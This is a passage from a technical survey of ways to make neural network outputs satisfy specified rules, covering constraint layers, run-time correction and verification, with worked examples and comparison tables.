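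Rules that connect several outputs need more care, because correcting one output can make another impossible to correct. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, built a layer for any set of linear inequalities that don't contradict each other. They use it in networks that generate artificial data tables, such as patient records in which the highest recorded haemoglobin level must not be below the lowest. The layer works as follows:

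1. Put the outputs in a fixed order.
2. Before training, combine the inequalities so that the last output cancels, which shows what they require of the earlier outputs alone. Repeat this for each output in turn.
3. When the network runs, go through the outputs in order. For each one, compute its lower and upper limits from the outputs already corrected, and move it to the nearest limit if it lies outside them.

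Suppose the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5. Together they imply x₁ > 5, which step 2 adds. If the raw outputs are (7, 3), the layer leaves x₁ at 7 and moves x₂ to just above 5, such as 5.1. If they are (3, 3), it moves both to 5.1. Without the added inequality, the layer would have left x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ could then be both above 5 and at most 3. The combined inequalities ensure that every output has at least one permitted value when the layer reaches it, so the layer always succeeds.

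The order in which the outputs are corrected affects the result. If the raw outputs are (6, 8), correcting x₁ first gives (6, 6), and correcting x₂ first gives (8, 8). Neither order gives the nearest permitted point, (7, 7). Stoian and colleagues therefore choose the order based on how well the original network models each output.

Strict inequalities need a margin, like the 0.1 above. Stoian and colleagues' implementation sets it to the smallest positive number the computer can represent. If this is taken literally, it fails near 5, because 32-bit numbers there are about 0.0000005 apart and 5 plus the margin rounds back to 5. A margin such as 0.00001 avoids the problem.

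The tests covered five kinds of generator on six data sets. The layer eliminated rule violations, which had affected more than half of the generated rows in 16 of the 30 combinations. Training with the layer also tended to make the artificial data more useful for training other models. Generating 1,000 rows took at most 0.03 seconds longer with the layer in 29 of the 30 combinations. The list of combined inequalities can grow exponentially when many rules share the same outputs, although this didn't happen in these tests.

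Other layers accept other kinds of rule:

- **Yes-or-no labels.** Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *CCN+*, enforce any propositional rule on a network's labels, such as "no traffic light is both red and green". Semantic probabilistic layers also enforce propositional rules. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, offer layers for propositional and linear rules in one software package.
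- **"Or" between inequalities.** Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2022), in *MultiplexNet*, give the network a separate output formula for each alternative. For "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", one formula always returns at least 2 and the other at most −2, and the network learns which to use. Stoian and colleagues object that this quickly becomes impractical for moderately complex rules.
- **Separated sets of permitted values.** The Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), which Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) present in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extends the linear layer to any combination of "and", "or" and "not". If an output must lie between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, DRL moves 2.9 to 2 and 3.1 to 4. Probabilistic algebraic layers (PAL) also handle such non-convex sets.
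- **Limits that depend on the input.** *CAffNet* (2026) enforces any number of linear inequalities whose coefficients vary with the input.
- **Curved limits.** Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, correct the output in repeated small steps. They prove that it can come as close to satisfying non-linear rules as the user wants, but only under certain regularity conditions.

None of these layers can enforce a rule that relates the outputs at different inputs, and robustness is the most important such rule. A layer that keeps every output between 0 and 1 still allows the network to return 0 at one input and 1 at an almost identical one. DRL can make this worse, since it turned a difference of 0.2 between raw outputs into a difference of 2. The layers also can't enforce rules about the correct label, because the label of a new image is unknown. Special architectures such as the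 monotonic one do guarantee a relation between the outputs at different inputs, but each handles only one kind of rule.

### Correcting the output at run time

A program can also apply the correction outside the network, after training. This is useful when a company has bought a model it can't retrain. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) develops such programs for controllers. It argues that constraint layers need access to the network's internals, but they don't always. Stoian and colleagues also tested their linear layer as a separate step on finished generators. It removed all violations and hardly changed data quality, but it brought little of the improvement gained by training with the layer.

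The correction can be a fixed formula or a solver that looks for the nearest permitted output. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares the two on artificial tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network that ignores the rules. The ratio is the number of conditions per yes-or-no output.

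| Ratio | CCN+ layer in training | Solver at run time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 | +3.86 |
| 3 | +0.02 | +2.90 |
| 4 | −1.58 | +1.60 |

With numerical outputs, DRL increased the error, while the solver reduced it. DRL's preparation step also ran out of time at the higher ratios. But these tasks may favour the solver, because the benchmark can create its correct answers by the solver's own method, which is to move a network's outputs to the nearest permitted ones. The layers did better on real data, where the PiShield paper reports that training with them raised the score for detecting road events from 0.288 to 0.303, and for predicting gene functions from 0.225 to 0.241.

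A solver has to finish before the system needs the output, which matters more for an aircraft than for a data table. The correction must also make sense in the application. Suppose the ACAS Xu network scores "clear of conflict" at 0.9 and the four turns at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which violates property 2. The nearest correction lowers 0.9 to just below 0.8. The property now holds, but the turn scored 0.5 is still the lowest, so the aircraft receives the same advice. If that advice was the problem, the engineer needs a different specification.

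A program can run a verifier on the region around each new input and refuse to answer unless the verifier proves the network robust there. With De Palma's better network, the program would refuse at most about 36 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, but this allows the verifier up to ten minutes per image. A system that must answer immediately would need faster, looser bounds and would refuse more often.

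### Penalties or guarantees

A penalty in the loss guarantees nothing by itself, but an engineer can verify the network after training, and a successful proof holds however the network was trained. Hoernle and colleagues overlook this when they argue that a penalty is unsuitable for safety-critical uses that require full satisfaction. Their reason is that training minimises a mixture of data error and violation. The disadvantage of a penalty is that training may never produce a network that passes, whereas an output layer that enforces the specification satisfies it from the start.

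Flinkow and colleagues defend losses on the grounds that they don't require a particular architecture or kind of data and can be combined with constraint layers. Capucci and colleagues also stress that the method applies to any model. This generality matters most for robustness, which the output layers above can't enforce. For a simple limit on the outputs, there is little reason to rely on a loss alone, since a layer guarantees the limit with almost no overhead. An engineer with both kinds of rule can put the output limits into a layer and train the whole network, including that layer, with a loss for the other rules.

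| Remedy | Guarantee | Admissible specifications | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a specification loss | None until a verifier finds a proof | Any formula with usable slopes, including robustness | Training, tuning and verification; often some accuracy |
| Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples | Whole region, if the loop ends | Any formula the verifier accepts | One verification per round; may never end |
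| Provable repair of one layer | Chosen points, lines or two-dimensional slices | Linear output conditions without "or" | Seconds to hours; accuracy elsewhere may fall |
| Output layer | Every output, apart from rounding; for curved limits, up to a tolerance | Propositional rules or inequalities on the outputs at one input | Preparation can grow exponentially; accuracy may rise or fall |
| Run-time correction | Every output the system uses | Any condition a program can check and correct in time | Computing time per input; needs a safe replacement or a refusal |
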